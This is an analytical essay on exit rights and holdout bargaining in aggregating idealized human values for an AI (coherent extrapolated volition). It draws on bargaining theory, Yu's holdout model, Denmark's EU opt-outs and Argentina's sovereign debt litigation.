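# Threatening to Opt Out: Exit Rights as Bargaining Leverage When an AI Combines People's Idealized Values

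## What it means to leave an AI's combination of idealized values

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), proposed in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and understood themselves better, and would act where those wishes agree. Later designs vary the details, but they also start from many people's idealized values, meaning what each person would want under those conditions. They then combine those values by some rule and let an AI carry out the result.

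Someone who dislikes the result, or distrusts the process, may want to leave. An exit right is a standing permission to do so on stated terms. It protects people from a bad combination, and it also gives them bargaining power, since they can threaten to leave unless the others improve the terms for staying. A designer who wants the protection has to decide how much of that bargaining power to accept. "Leaving" is ambiguous, because a person can withdraw from either the input or the output of the combination.

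### Whose values the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is actually in box B, so in Yudkowsky's usage Fred's "volition" is box B. Extrapolating a person's volition means replacing the decision he makes with the one he would make if he knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person he wishes he were, and had "grown up farther together" with everyone else. To meet that last condition, the AI has to model people influencing one another, and the model can include bargaining, promises and threats. Yudkowsky grades an extrapolation by its spread (how unpredictable the result is), muddle (how much it contradicts itself) and distance (how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is today).

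The individual volitions must then cohere, which in the essay means strong agreement among clear and predictable volitions, with no strong disagreement to offset it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need more consensus to push humanity into one particular future than to rule one out. Where the future course of humanity's wishes is unpredictable, the AI leaves the options open. Yudkowsky was unsure of these rules even when he published them. In a late revision he demotes them to features that a later system might adopt, because a starting design that demands compromise about everything is very hard to replace.

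Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki page on which Yudkowsky later restated the proposal, names "currently existing humans" as the people whose values the AI should extrapolate. In its example, nearly everyone's idealized values would oppose an AI that turns people into paperclips, but nobody expects agreement on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If an extrapolation found no agreement even about the paperclips, Yudkowsky would first suspect that extrapolation had been defined wrongly.

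The extrapolation base is the set of people whose idealized values the AI combines. On Arbital, it includes everyone alive and leaves out animals and the dead, partly out of moral caution. If animals deserve protection, people's idealized values will lead the AI to protect them, and if they don't, a designer who put animals in the base has made a permanent mistake. Another reason is openly political. Living people, unlike animals and the dead, might get angry at the project or withdraw their support. The base also includes small children and uncontacted tribes, even though they have no support to withdraw. Yudkowsky includes them on the grounds that ignoring powerless living people would be shabby, that they will live in the resulting future, that their relatives might take offence, and that "everyone alive" is a simple line to draw.

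So the ability to walk away already has some influence on who counts. A commenter on the Arbital page argues that if the purpose of including everyone is to get cooperation instead of conflict, the natural rule is to give each individual enough influence that he has no incentive to defect. Equal weights don't do this, because they drastically cut the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, whose defection would hurt the project most. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but it has the ugly implication that weights should follow the power to disrupt.

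The 2004 design contains no individual exit right. Yudkowsky considered basing the AI on each person's own volition, with everyone free to decide how far other people's wishes should affect them. He rejected this as a starting point because separate individual volitions could not rewrite the rules that separate them, so any mistake in those rules would last forever. A collective process, by contrast, can decide to dissolve itself into individual domains. In the questions at the end of the essay, a correspondent, Christian Rovner, makes the narrower request that a minority should have power over itself but not over anyone else. Yudkowsky answers that this already builds the individual design into the structure. He admits that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a system that allows coercion.

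The essay instead offers a collective exit. If humanity's combined volition is that nobody should carry out its combined volition, the system replaces itself or shuts down. The argument against individual exits is strongest against a permanent partition of the world into private domains. It is much weaker against the interesting designs, which give people a limited exit right that the collective could later amend.

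### A parliament of delegates

CEV in outline does not settle how to combine values that really conflict. Arbital borrows an answer from Nick Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty* (2009), which addresses a different problem, how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. Bostrom suggested imagining a moral parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who gives 90% to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the total of happiness, might then live selfishly but still donate part of her income to reducing existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates concede most issues in exchange for the one they care about.

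*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) works this out in more detail and recommends a voting rule called proportional chances voting. The delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes across issues, propose new options or agree on a compromise. Each then casts one vote, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Under plurality voting, 51 delegates out of 100 can ignore the other 49, but under proportional chances voting the 49 have a 49% chance of getting whatever they vote for, so the 51 have good reason to offer them something.

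Newberry and Ord work through an example in which delegates order dinner. Forty find only the pork pie acceptable, 30 only the linguine with clams, 10 only the lentil curry, and 20 anything without pork. The curry has the fewest firm supporters, but nobody strongly objects to it, and they judge, informally, that bargaining would most plausibly end there. They add a rule that Bostrom had already proposed, under which the delegates bargain believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. This keeps the incentive to compromise and removes the risk that a fringe option wins the lottery. It works only because the delegates are imaginary and the designer can stipulate that they don't know the real rule.

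Delegates cannot leave this parliament, but they can refuse a compromise and vote for their own favourite. If every delegate did so, each could expect the random-dictator point, which is its expected payoff if one delegate, drawn with probability proportional to weight, decided everything. A delegate's bargaining power comes from comparing each offer with that fallback. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reproduces a comment in which Bostrom wants to stipulate that delegates do not engage in "blackmail etc." and says that he has no full specification of what this excludes.

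That gap is more serious when the parliament's delegates represent people instead of moral theories. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, one of a series of critiques of CEV by Thomas Cederborg, describes the resulting design, in which each living person has a delegate and billions of delegates negotiate over what the AI will do. Some of those billions of people certainly want to injure others, whereas the moral theories in one person's head are rarely aimed at injuring one another, as Cederborg points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025).

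### Exclusion and exemption

A person can leave on the input side, the output side, or both. Exclusion means that her values stay out of the extrapolation base, although the outcome may still apply to her. Exemption means that the outcome does not apply to her, whether or not her values went into it. Suppose the combined values of humanity favour a world without ageing, which is one of the background conditions that Yudkowsky himself would like to change. Four people could each stand in a different relation to that decision.

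| | Subject to the outcome | Exempt from the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Values in the base** | Inés, a nurse. Her idealized values help to shape the decision, and she stops ageing. | Tomasz, a monk. His idealized values help to shape the decision for everyone else, and he goes on ageing in his monastery. |
| **Values outside the base** | Ruth, a retired judge, refuses to let the AI model her mind. Other people's values settle the matter, and she stops ageing anyway. | Kofi, a fisherman, refuses the modelling and the treatment. He has no influence on the decision and goes on ageing. |

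CEV as Yudkowsky describes it puts every living human in Inés's position. Animals are in Ruth's position, and so are many living people under any plan to extrapolate the values of only part of humankind, such as the one *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* defends. Kofi's situation is probably what most people picture when they hear "opting out". Tomasz has the most comfortable position of the four, since he votes on a rule that he will not have to live under.

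Exclusion and exemption make very different threats. With exclusion, Ruth gives up her influence over the AI but is still subject to what it does. Cederborg argues that someone whose values are pooled with billions of others has no meaningful say over what the AI wants for her. If he is right, Ruth loses almost nothing by being excluded, and her threat to leave worries nobody unless the rules require her consent or a great many people go with her. Exemption is worth more to the person who leaves, and it can hurt the others more, for instance when the plan depends on her labour, her land or her share of the cost. But exemption is not always possible. Tomasz can go on ageing in a monastery, but he cannot be exempted from a decision about the composition of the atmosphere.

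Cederborg proposes a narrower protection than either. The AI would ignore any preference about a person, whom he calls Steve, unless the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of the AI's taking it into account. This would protect Steve only from other people's preferences about him in particular. His own values would stay in the base, and he would still live in the resulting world.

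### When a threat to leave can come

An exit threat is an announced intention to leave, made to change the terms for staying. What it can achieve depends on how much everyone knows when they hear it.

Before any extrapolation, the people making threats are living people, such as a funder, an engineer, a government, or a member of the public who has so far decided not to oppose the project. They can withhold money, work or political support. They do not yet know what the combination will contain, and Yudkowsky relies on this. On Arbital, he compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can still agree on the experimental method, more easily while there is no answer yet. Ignorance also weakens an exit threat, because a person who cannot tell whether she would gain or lose from the plan has trouble deciding what to demand, but it does not weaken the threat of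 someone whose cooperation the project cannot do without.

During the extrapolation, the threats come from idealized delegates inside a model, and no living person need have intended them. A delegate might refuse a compromise because the idealized person objects to it, or because refusing would win a better deal. Arbital's safeguard gives the project's contributors a yes-or-no check on the result, and for this reason it has the AI delete the delegates' worries about that check.

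Once the result is known, living people can react to it, and they know what they stand to lose. Yudkowsky expects them to react badly even to a good outcome, as Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from much of the America of 2000. He therefore hesitates to let anyone look. If someone must, he suggests a "Last Judge" who sees the outcome and returns a single bit, proceed or stop. He forbids the programmers to adjust a running CEV but lets them switch it off at any point before the final launch. Limiting the judge to one bit also usefully prevents the judge from asking for better terms, though Yudkowsky does not discuss this effect. An exit right that living people can use after the result is known, and while talking to one another, would let them ask for such terms.

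A party can use the same few tactics at each of these moments. It can hold out, withholding consent that others need until they offer something in return. It can free-ride, benefiting from what others provide without having to contribute. It can also move the disagreement point, changing the payoffs from which a bargaining rule measures everyone's gains (usually what each party would get without a deal) so that the rule awards it more.

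### What kind of evidence there is

No such system exists, so nobody has ever left one. *Position* (2026), which would ground an AI's conduct in honesty, competence and predictable rules, objects that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem" first. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a precursor but drops the assumption that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky, who proposed CEV, added a note to Arbital in 2023 saying that it was probably not a good move for unenhanced humans to attempt. The choice of target is also still open. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists it as a normative problem distinct from the technical ones, and cites an argument by Baum and Slavkovik that aggregating people's preferences may only move the normative choices somewhere else. Those choices can move into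 the terms on which people leave.

The evidence about exit rights consists of arguments, theorems and analogies. A theorem about bargaining is guaranteed to hold only for parties who satisfy its assumptions. Analogies with treaties, unions or companies show how real people behave when they are allowed to leave, but in those settings no AI is modelling what they would want on reflection. Neither theorems nor analogies can show what an actual combination of idealized values would do.

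### Two parties and ten units

To compare the tactics, suppose that one party, L, may leave, and that everyone else acts as a single party, R. If L joins, a common plan yields 10 units of benefit for the two to divide. If L leaves quietly, L has 2 units and R has 6. Leaving quietly means that L takes both exclusion and exemption and does R no damage while leaving.

The example assumes that units mean the same thing to both parties and that one party can transfer them to the other. Idealized values have no such common scale, and Newberry and Ord count the lack of an accepted one among the main difficulties in weighing moral theories against each other. The simplification does little harm when the aim is to see how a rule responds to a threat.

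The parties have 8 units in total if they separate, so L's joining adds 2. L does better outside than with any share below 2, and R does better without L than with any arrangement that gives L more than 4. Any division that both prefer to separating therefore gives L between 2 and 4 units. The assumptions so far don't determine where in that range L's share falls.

Leverage is the difference between what a party gets by threatening to leave and what it would get without the threat. Write *t* for L's share after a threat and *n* for its share without one:

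leverage = *t* − *n*

L can get 2 units by leaving. If the plan would have given L 3 units, and R raises this to 3.5 because L threatens to go, L's leverage is 0.5. Carrying out the threat would have left L a whole unit worse off, so R might have done better to ignore it. If the plan would have given L only 1 unit, and the threat raises this to 2, L's leverage is 1, twice as much, yet L gets no more than it could have had alone. In this second case, the exit right does what its defenders want. A designer who tried to drive leverage to zero would remove L's defence against a bad deal as well as its means of extracting a better one, so what L gets with the threat (*t*) should be compared with the 2 units it could get outside, as well as with what it would get without the threat (*n*).

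## Writing the exit terms so that a holdout gains little

L's share can fall anywhere from 2 to 4 units because L would have 2 outside and R would have 6 without L. The exit terms help set what each side would have if L left. They must settle what a leaver keeps, which might include her resources, the AI's protection and a vote on later decisions. They must also settle how much the people who stay lose when she goes, and whether she may come back.

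The top of that range depends on how much R would lose without L. If R could make 8 alone instead of 6, R would refuse to give L more than 2 and L would refuse to take less, so L would get 2. An exit like this is severable, meaning that the people who stay lose nothing by it. L can still threaten to leave if it is offered less than 2, but the threat cannot get it more than 2.

Other changes to the terms have quite different effects on the range, as the same ten units show.

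| Exit terms | L outside | R without L | L's share if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 2 | 6 | 2 to 4 |
| L pays R a fee of 1 on leaving | 1 | 7 | 1 to 3 |
| L forfeits 1 on leaving and nobody receives it | 1 | 6 | 1 to 4 |
| R can fully replace L | 2 | 8 | 2 |

A fee lowers the whole range, so it weakens L's protection against a bad deal as much as its power to get a good one. Forfeiture is worse because it makes L more desperate without giving R any less reason to pay. Only replacement removes L's bargaining power without weakening its protection.

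Replacement usually uses up some resources, though. If R has to put 1 unit into a backup in advance, whether or not L stays, the common plan yields 9 and R alone makes 7. L still gets 2, and R gets 7. Without the backup, R would have had 10 minus whatever it conceded to L, so the backup leaves R better off only if L would otherwise have taken more than 3.

Exclusion from a base of billions is almost automatically severable, since one person's values hardly change the result. Exemption is severable only if the plan works as well without the leaver. A cure for ageing, for example, would work as well for everyone else if Tomasz, the monk, were exempt. A designer can make more exits severable by splitting the plan into parts that work separately.

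A person who can leave and return freely can threaten to leave again before every decision. A ban on return would prevent this, but it would also shut out anyone who left by mistake, and people will make mistakes about something as unfamiliar as an AI acting on their idealized values. A compromise is to let people who left return on the terms in force when they come back, with no new negotiation.

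### Why everyone wants to sign last

Severability fails most completely when a project needs everybody's consent. Suppose ten people must all agree to a project worth 10, and each gets nothing if it fails. An organiser collects their signatures one at a time. The first nine people settle for 0.5 each, leaving 5.5. The tenth can demand all of the remainder, because the other nine prefer 0.5 to nothing.

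The ninth person can foresee this and would rather wait, and so would each person before them. So the project may never start, even though many ways of dividing the 10 units would leave all ten people better off.

The organiser could offer each person 1 unit on condition that all ten sign by Friday, and promise to abandon the project otherwise. If people believe her, the tenth person signs because the alternative is getting nothing. Yu (2025), in *A General Theory of Holdouts*, shows that a unanimity rule solves the problem this way whenever the organiser can commit to calling the deal off. Yet Yu finds almost no examples outside land assembly, where a developer needs every plot on a site.

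The difficulty arises on Friday evening, when nine people have signed and the tenth asks for 3. The nine can cover the extra 2 by giving up a little over 0.2 each, which leaves each of them nearly 0.8. They would lose everything by abandoning the project, so they agree, as the tenth person expected.

People can also gain by holding out when nobody has a veto. In Grossman and Hart's 1980 model of company takeovers, one of the classic cases Yu's theory covers, a bidder who could make a company more valuable tries to buy it from many small shareholders. Each shareholder reasons that his few shares will not decide whether the bid succeeds, and that if it does, the shares he has kept will be worth the full improved price. He therefore refuses anything lower, and at that price the bidder makes no profit. Grossman and Hart thought a unanimity rule impractical here because a holdout would expect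 a secret bribe and some shareholders never respond. An AI project that sought the consent of every living person would immediately face the second problem, since small children and uncontacted tribes cannot respond.

### Threats to punish holdouts

Yu gives an example in which a debtor owes three creditors 6 each but has assets worth only 9, so each can expect 3. Every creditor who exchanges his old claim for a new one raises the value of the assets by 1. If all three do so, the assets are worth 12 and each could have 4. But if two accept and one refuses, the assets are worth 11, the holdout collects his full 6, and the other two get 2.5 each, less than the 3 they could expect before the exchange. Each creditor hopes to be the holdout, and no cash offer that the debtor can afford will satisfy all three.

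The debtor can break the deadlock by threatening to pay holdouts last. It offers each creditor one cent if all accept. If anyone refuses, each creditor who accepted gets a claim of 6 that the debtor must pay first. A lone holdout would then be behind two claims totalling 12 on assets worth 11, and would get nothing. So all three accept, and the debtor keeps almost all of the 12.

The remedy is alarming because the threat that overcomes holdouts also lets the debtor strip every creditor of what they are owed. Creditors are usually protected because the debtor may not want to carry out the threat. Yu's main result is that a punishment is credible only if the holdout bears its full cost. Moving a holdout's debt down the repayment order costs a bankrupt firm's owners nothing, since they are paid after him anyway. A takeover bidder holds the same kind of shares as the holdout, so she would lose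 money by making them worth less and would rather renegotiate after a refusal. Yu cites evidence consistent with this result. More than 66% of exchange offers in corporate debt restructurings give priority to those who accept, while more than 92% of successful takeovers use plain cash or stock, at an average premium of about 50%.

L and R are in the bidder's position. If L demands 3.5, R keeps 6.5 by agreeing and 6 by refusing, so L has no reason to believe that R would refuse. If R can make 8 alone, it loses nothing by refusing and needs no special power to commit itself. This is the best argument for a severable exit over a penalty.

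Yu shows that a little more power to punish holdouts can make the organiser's original threat less believable, because it also raises what the organiser can get by renegotiating after a refusal. Firmer protection for the holdout can have the opposite effect, because it leaves the organiser less to gain from renegotiating. This favours an exit clause that guarantees what a leaver keeps over one that leaves it open to negotiation. The guarantee matters even more if an AI enforces the terms, because an AI that carries out a fixed rule might be able to keep a threat that a company or a government would drop, and so might be able to buy everyone's consent for a cent.

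### What an 80% rule changes

Suppose eight of the ten people can now bind the other two. Once seven have signed for 0.5 each, the organiser needs only one more signature and has three people to ask. If one of them demands 5.5, the organiser can ask another. Blocking the project would require all three to refuse, and any of them could agree to sign for a modest payment.

This puts the people outside the majority at a disadvantage. Eight signatories could divide the 10 units among themselves, at 1.25 each, and leave the other two with nothing. They could also approve a project that does more harm than good. If it gives eight people 0.5 each and takes 3 from each of the other two, it passes even though the group loses 2 units overall. Under unanimity, the two would have demanded at least 6 in compensation, which the eight could not have covered from their gains of 4, and the project would rightly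 have failed.

Among eight billion people, an 80% rule would let the AI proceed over the objections of 1.6 billion. A lower threshold makes holding out harder but lets the majority impose a loss on more people. The two protections work best together, with a voting threshold for decisions that have to apply to everyone and exemptions for decisions that do not. A dissenter who can be exempted does not need to stop the others to protect herself.

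### Denmark and the Maastricht Treaty

On 2 June 1992, 50.7% of Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, the founding treaty of the European Union. *Denmark*, a summary on the EU's legal website EUR-Lex, explains that the treaty could not take effect until all twelve member states had ratified it. Denmark could therefore block the whole treaty, like the tenth signer. It also had a good deal to lose. The Copenhagen Post's *Not quite in, not quite out* (2012) describes widespread fear that the country would have to leave the union.

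The twelve governments agreed terms in Edinburgh that December, and the European Council's *Decision of the Heads of State and Government* (1994) sets them out. Denmark stayed out of the single currency and kept control of its monetary policy. It took no part in decisions with defence implications and gave up its turn in the Union's presidency whenever such decisions arose. It also agreed not to prevent closer cooperation among the other members. Denmark could drop all or part of the arrangement at any time, but would then have to apply every relevant measure already in force. The governments did not change the treaty's text, and the exemptions applied only to Denmark. On 18 May 1993, 56.8% of Danish voters accepted the treaty on this basis.

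Denmark's veto could have blocked the whole treaty for the other eleven members, but Denmark mostly won exemptions from parts that the others could carry out without it, such as the common currency. One of its demands turned out to suit every member. Denmark wanted the EU to make clear that EU citizenship does not replace national citizenship, and the Amsterdam treaty of 1997 adopted this for all members, according to University College Dublin's *Why Denmark is voting on its defence relationship with the EU*. A designer who treats every holdout as an extortionist will miss objections like this one.

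The terms also gave Denmark a reason to think before staying out, without punishing it. Denmark lost its say over the matters it was exempt from. When the EU's migration pact came into force in June 2026, it did not bind Denmark, and Konkret24's *Jak Dania "załatwiła sobie" zwolnienie z paktu migracyjnego?* (2026), a Polish fact-check, points out that Denmark had neither negotiated nor voted on it. Because of the opt-out, Danish police also have no direct access to the databases of Europol, the EU's police agency, and must go through a Danish-speaking employee there, according to B.T.'s *Regeringen åbner for afstemning om retsforbeholdet* (2026).

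Danes have weighed these costs one area at a time. In 2000, 53.1% voted against adopting the euro. In 2015, they voted against replacing the justice opt-out with a right to opt in case by case. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, almost 67% voted to end the defence opt-out. TRT World's *Denmark says 'yes' to joining EU joint defence policy* reported that this would mainly let Danish officials stay in the room when the other members discussed defence. In June 2026, the foreign minister raised the idea of another vote on justice, but B.T.'s *Mette F.: Vi har ingen planer om folkeafstemning om retsforbeholdet* (2026) reported that the prime minister said in August that the government had no plans for one.

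Poland cannot now get what Denmark got, because Denmark objected while its signature was still needed. Konkret24 explains that Poland accepted the EU treaties before it joined in 2004 and ratified the Lisbon treaty in 2009, so nobody needs its signature any more.

The analogy with an AI project fails in several places. Denmark had a currency, a police force and a parliament that kept working whatever the other eleven members did. A person exempt from a powerful AI's plan may depend on that same AI to leave her enough to live on. The treaty divided neatly into policy areas, and Danish voters could read it before they voted, whereas people choosing whether to enter an extrapolation would not know its result. The right to return was worth a lot because the Union would still be there in thirty years. A similar right may be worth much less to someone who refuses a treatment against ageing and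 changes her mind at ninety.

### Argentina's bondholders

Unlike Denmark, which held out for an exemption, the investors who held out against Argentina wanted money. Argentina stopped paying its bondholders in 2001. Yu puts the debt at $132 billion, while *Historic Republic of Argentina Sovereign Debt Litigation and Bond Offering* (2016), from Cravath, the law firm that acted for Argentina, puts it at about $80 billion. In 2005 and again in 2010, Argentina offered creditors a settlement worth roughly 30 cents on the dollar, according to Fortune (2016). According to Makoff's *Argentina's Debt Saga 2001-2016* (2024), 76% had settled after the first offer and 92% after the second.

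The rest included hedge funds that made a practice of buying poor countries' distressed debt "for pennies on the dollar", according to Courthouse News' *Argentina Reaches $4.6B Deal With Bond Holdouts*. For years their exit was severable, and refusing to settle brought them little. Argentina paid the creditors who had settled but not the holdouts, whose attempts to seize its assets failed.

The American judge Thomas Griesa changed that on 23 February 2012, when he forbade Argentina to pay the creditors who had settled unless it also paid the holdouts. He relied on a clause in the original bonds promising equal treatment, as Jones Day's *Sovereign Debt Update* explains. An appeals court upheld the order, and in October 2013 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The order took effect in June 2014 and Argentina defaulted again. Creditors with at most 8% of the debt could now stop payment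 on the other 92%, so Argentina needed their agreement even though they held no more bonds than before.

In February 2016, Argentina settled with the main funds for about $4.65 billion. In April, the broadcaster VOA reported that holdouts had received more than $6 billion in all, with about $3 billion more in escrow for those who had not settled in time. Griesa lifted his order. Yu says that a government in Argentina's position would like to commit to never making a second offer. But Argentina made one in 2010, and in 2016 it paid funds that had turned down both offers. Yu cites an estimate that the delay also cost Argentine companies listed in the United States 30% of their equity value.

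The case strengthened support for better collective action clauses, which let a majority of bondholders bind the rest. Many existing clauses required a separate vote for each series of bonds. The World Economic Forum's *A better way to restructure government debt* (2014) explains that an investor could therefore buy 25% of one series fairly cheaply and block its restructuring. Greece paid such holdouts in full after its 2012 restructuring, at a cost of €6.5 billion.

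In October 2014, the board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF 2014) endorsed a single vote across all the affected bonds, with a threshold of 75% of the money owed. As a safeguard, every affected bondholder must receive the same offer or the same menu of offers. In the project with ten people, the same safeguard would stop eight of them from taking 1.25 each and leaving two with nothing.

The IMF's *The International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt Involving Private-Sector Creditors* (2020) reports that 91% of international government bonds issued since October 2014, by value, include the clauses, though about half of all outstanding bonds still lacked them in June 2020. Ecuador and Argentina were the first to use them, in 2020. Both relied on a milder version that needs approval from holders of two thirds of the total and half of each series, and nobody had yet tried the single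 vote. Restructurings since 2014 had taken 1.2 years on average, compared with 3.5 years between 1978 and 2010, and the IMF attributes much of the improvement to collective action clauses. Some of it may have come from more governments starting talks before they defaulted.

The same paper gives a rough market price for the power to hold out. While Ecuador was restructuring, its one bond without the new clauses traded above the others, and the IMF suggests that investors valued the better chance of blocking a deal. But the IMF also cites research finding that, in ordinary trading, investors accept lower yields on bonds with collective action clauses. Investors seem to like a rule against holdouts until they own a bond that would let them hold out, which is one reason to set exit terms before people know their positions.

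These clauses suit bondholders better than they suit people in an extrapolation base. Bondholders all want money, so an identical offer treats them more or less alike, but life without ageing is worth a great deal to one person and less than nothing to a monk who objects to it. A bondholder who loses the vote takes a financial loss, while a person who loses may have to live permanently in a world that she rejects. Investors can buy a blocking share, though, whereas nobody can buy up places in an extrapolation base unless the rules let people sell or delegate them. The holdouts won because a court in New York could make a government obey, but there may be no court that can make an AI honour an exit clause once it is powerful enough to carry out humanity's combined values.

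### Sponsors who can stop the project

Most members of the public have neither a veto like Denmark's nor a court order in their favour. Funders, leading researchers and governments may have something close to a veto, at least until the AI is running. Suppose L is a funder who would have 2 units outside the deal, and R could make only 1 unit without L. Then L's share can be anything from 2 to 9 units.

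The commenter on Arbital who wants each individual to have enough influence not to defect has people like this in mind. In the example, 2 units are enough. Above that, the funder already prefers to stay, so the argument doesn't justify giving it the other 7, however likely it is to demand them. But enough can be a lot. A state that could secure 7 units by building its own AI will leave if it gets less than 7.

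The objection to setting weights by power to disrupt is that company employees and heads of state would get far more of the future than anyone else. Such weights would also reward people for becoming dangerous. A government that expects its weight to match its power to disrupt has good reason to start a rival project before negotiations begin. Equal weights avoid this and are easy to check. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that Alice cannot appeal to Carol and Dennis to run the AI on her values and not Bob's unless they expect to agree with her more than with Bob. If they don't, including everybody is the obvious compromise.

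The commenter doubts that equality is so obvious. A rich person might propose weights that follow present influence, a traditionalist might add everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might argue for including future generations. The commenter also answers the more hopeful defence that a powerful AI will make the world so rich that sponsors won't care about their exact share. That may hold for people who only want pleasant lives, but many people also want the world as a whole to go a certain way, and no amount of wealth can satisfy two people whose wishes for the world conflict.

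The commenter is right, and sponsors with strong views about the world will be the hardest to keep. Still, the argument shows only that the project must give them some reason to stay, not that the reason must be extra weight in the base. Extra weight is a poor way to reward a sponsor because everyone else has to live with the result. Money, public credit or a safeguard against disaster may work instead.

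Arbital describes a safeguard of this type, a yes-or-no check for the project's contributors. The AI combines the contributors' idealized values separately, weighted by contribution, and tests the general result against them. If the result fails, the AI makes a new combination, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people if it had unchecked power. If that fails too, the AI shuts down safely. Yudkowsky has in mind a case where 90% of humanity would, even on reflection, accept a world in which they could own and hurt artificial people. He thinks fairness would not oblige the builders to run an AI that they would regret having built.

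The contributors could easily use such a veto as leverage by rejecting a tolerable result in the hope of a better one. Yudkowsky therefore has the AI remove from their extrapolated judgment any thought that the fallback, or a fresh start, might suit them better, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. Much like a severable exit, this protects them without giving them a larger share, but nobody else has this protection.

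The safeguard works on the contributors' idealized values inside the AI, but it does nothing about a living funder who threatens to stop paying next month. The project can deal with him by having several funders, collecting money in advance and making sure no single laboratory holds knowledge the others need. He will worry that after launch, when the AI no longer needs his money, the people running it could ignore the terms he agreed to. Arbital suggests setting up commitments or checks and balances early, so that whoever builds the AI later is still working on everyone's values.

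None of these measures makes a state severable if it can build a comparable AI alone. The others can offer it more or make going alone less attractive, for instance through an agreement that also restrains its rivals. If they can do neither, equal weights will not keep it in the project.

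## Choosing the disagreement point

The original exit terms still allow L to get anywhere from 2 to 4 of the 10 units. A bargaining rule picks one division by measuring each party's gain from a disagreement point. Anyone who can move that point can change the division without leaving or threatening to leave.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The standard rule, from a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash, picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) compares an option that gives two bargainers gains of 4 each with one that gives them 2 and 6. The total is 8 either way, but the products are 16 and 12, so the rule picks the equal gains.

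Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. Rescaling one party's payoffs must not change the outcome. No available alternative may make one party better off without making another worse off. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that the rule would not have picked must not change the outcome.

The condition about rescaling is useful here because people's idealized values have no common scale. Multiplying all of one person's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the best option stays the best. Nobody can therefore gain by reporting the same preferences with larger numbers.

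Equal treatment of the parties is awkward when one party is a fisherman and the other is the rest of humanity. The asymmetric version of the rule therefore gives each party a weight p, and the weights sum to 1. If u is what a party gets and d is its disagreement payoff, the rule maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

When the parties can transfer payoffs one for one, as L and R can, this has a simple solution. At the best division, shifting a tiny amount from one party to another cannot raise the product, which means that each party's gain must be proportional to its weight. Let S be the total to divide and D the sum of all the disagreement payoffs. The gains add up to S − D, so

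share of party i = dᵢ + pᵢ(S − D)

If no deal means leaving quietly, the disagreement payoffs are 2 for L and 6 for R, and 2 units remain to share. With equal weights, L gets 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and R gets 7.

If L's weight is only 0.1, L gets 2.2 units. The weight applies only to the 2 units that cooperation adds, and L's disagreement payoff supplies the rest of its share. Giving every person the same weight therefore equalizes much less than it seems to, because a state that could secure 7 units alone starts from 7, no matter how few people live there.

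Weights do at least keep a group from gaining by splitting into factions that want the same thing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that the result stays the same if one party is replaced with two identical copies that divide its weight between them.

### Whether this is a good way to compromise

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the Nash rule to moral theories, as a way of making Bostrom's parliament precise. The rule's main rival is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option by each theory, multiplying each score by the theory's probability and adding the results. Unlike the Nash rule, this requires a common scale for the scores. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively judged the Nash rule inferior to at least one version of the rival. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach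 to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

Two of the draft's objections also apply to people. One is that the rule depends only on expected payoffs, so it treats a certain 3 units for L and 7 for R as equivalent to a lottery in which L gets all ten with probability 0.3 and R gets them otherwise. According to the draft, this is unattractive because donors who want to split their money between two causes are rarely just as happy to toss a coin for all of it.

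The other complaint is that the result depends on how many decisions the parties settle at once. In the draft's example, Jenny is equally unsure between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must kill one person or let two die, and she must also give a million dollars either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The donation matters far more under utilitarianism, and the killing matters far more under common-sense morality. If she treats the choices separately, the rule tells her to toss a coin for each, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. If she treats them as a package, the rule tells her to kill nobody and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 out of 10 on both theories.

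When a plan is split into severable parts and the parties bargain over each part separately, they cannot trade concessions on one part for concessions on another. It would be better to bargain over the whole plan and then let people take exemptions from its parts, as long as the bargain sets the terms of those exemptions in advance.

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining by arguing that someone torn between moral theories needs a compromise between them more than a good gamble. This claim is open to dispute when the parties to the bargain are theories, but it needs much less defence when they are people.

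There is also some evidence that the rule matches what people consider a fair compromise. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one example, one proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another cuts it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has a far larger product.

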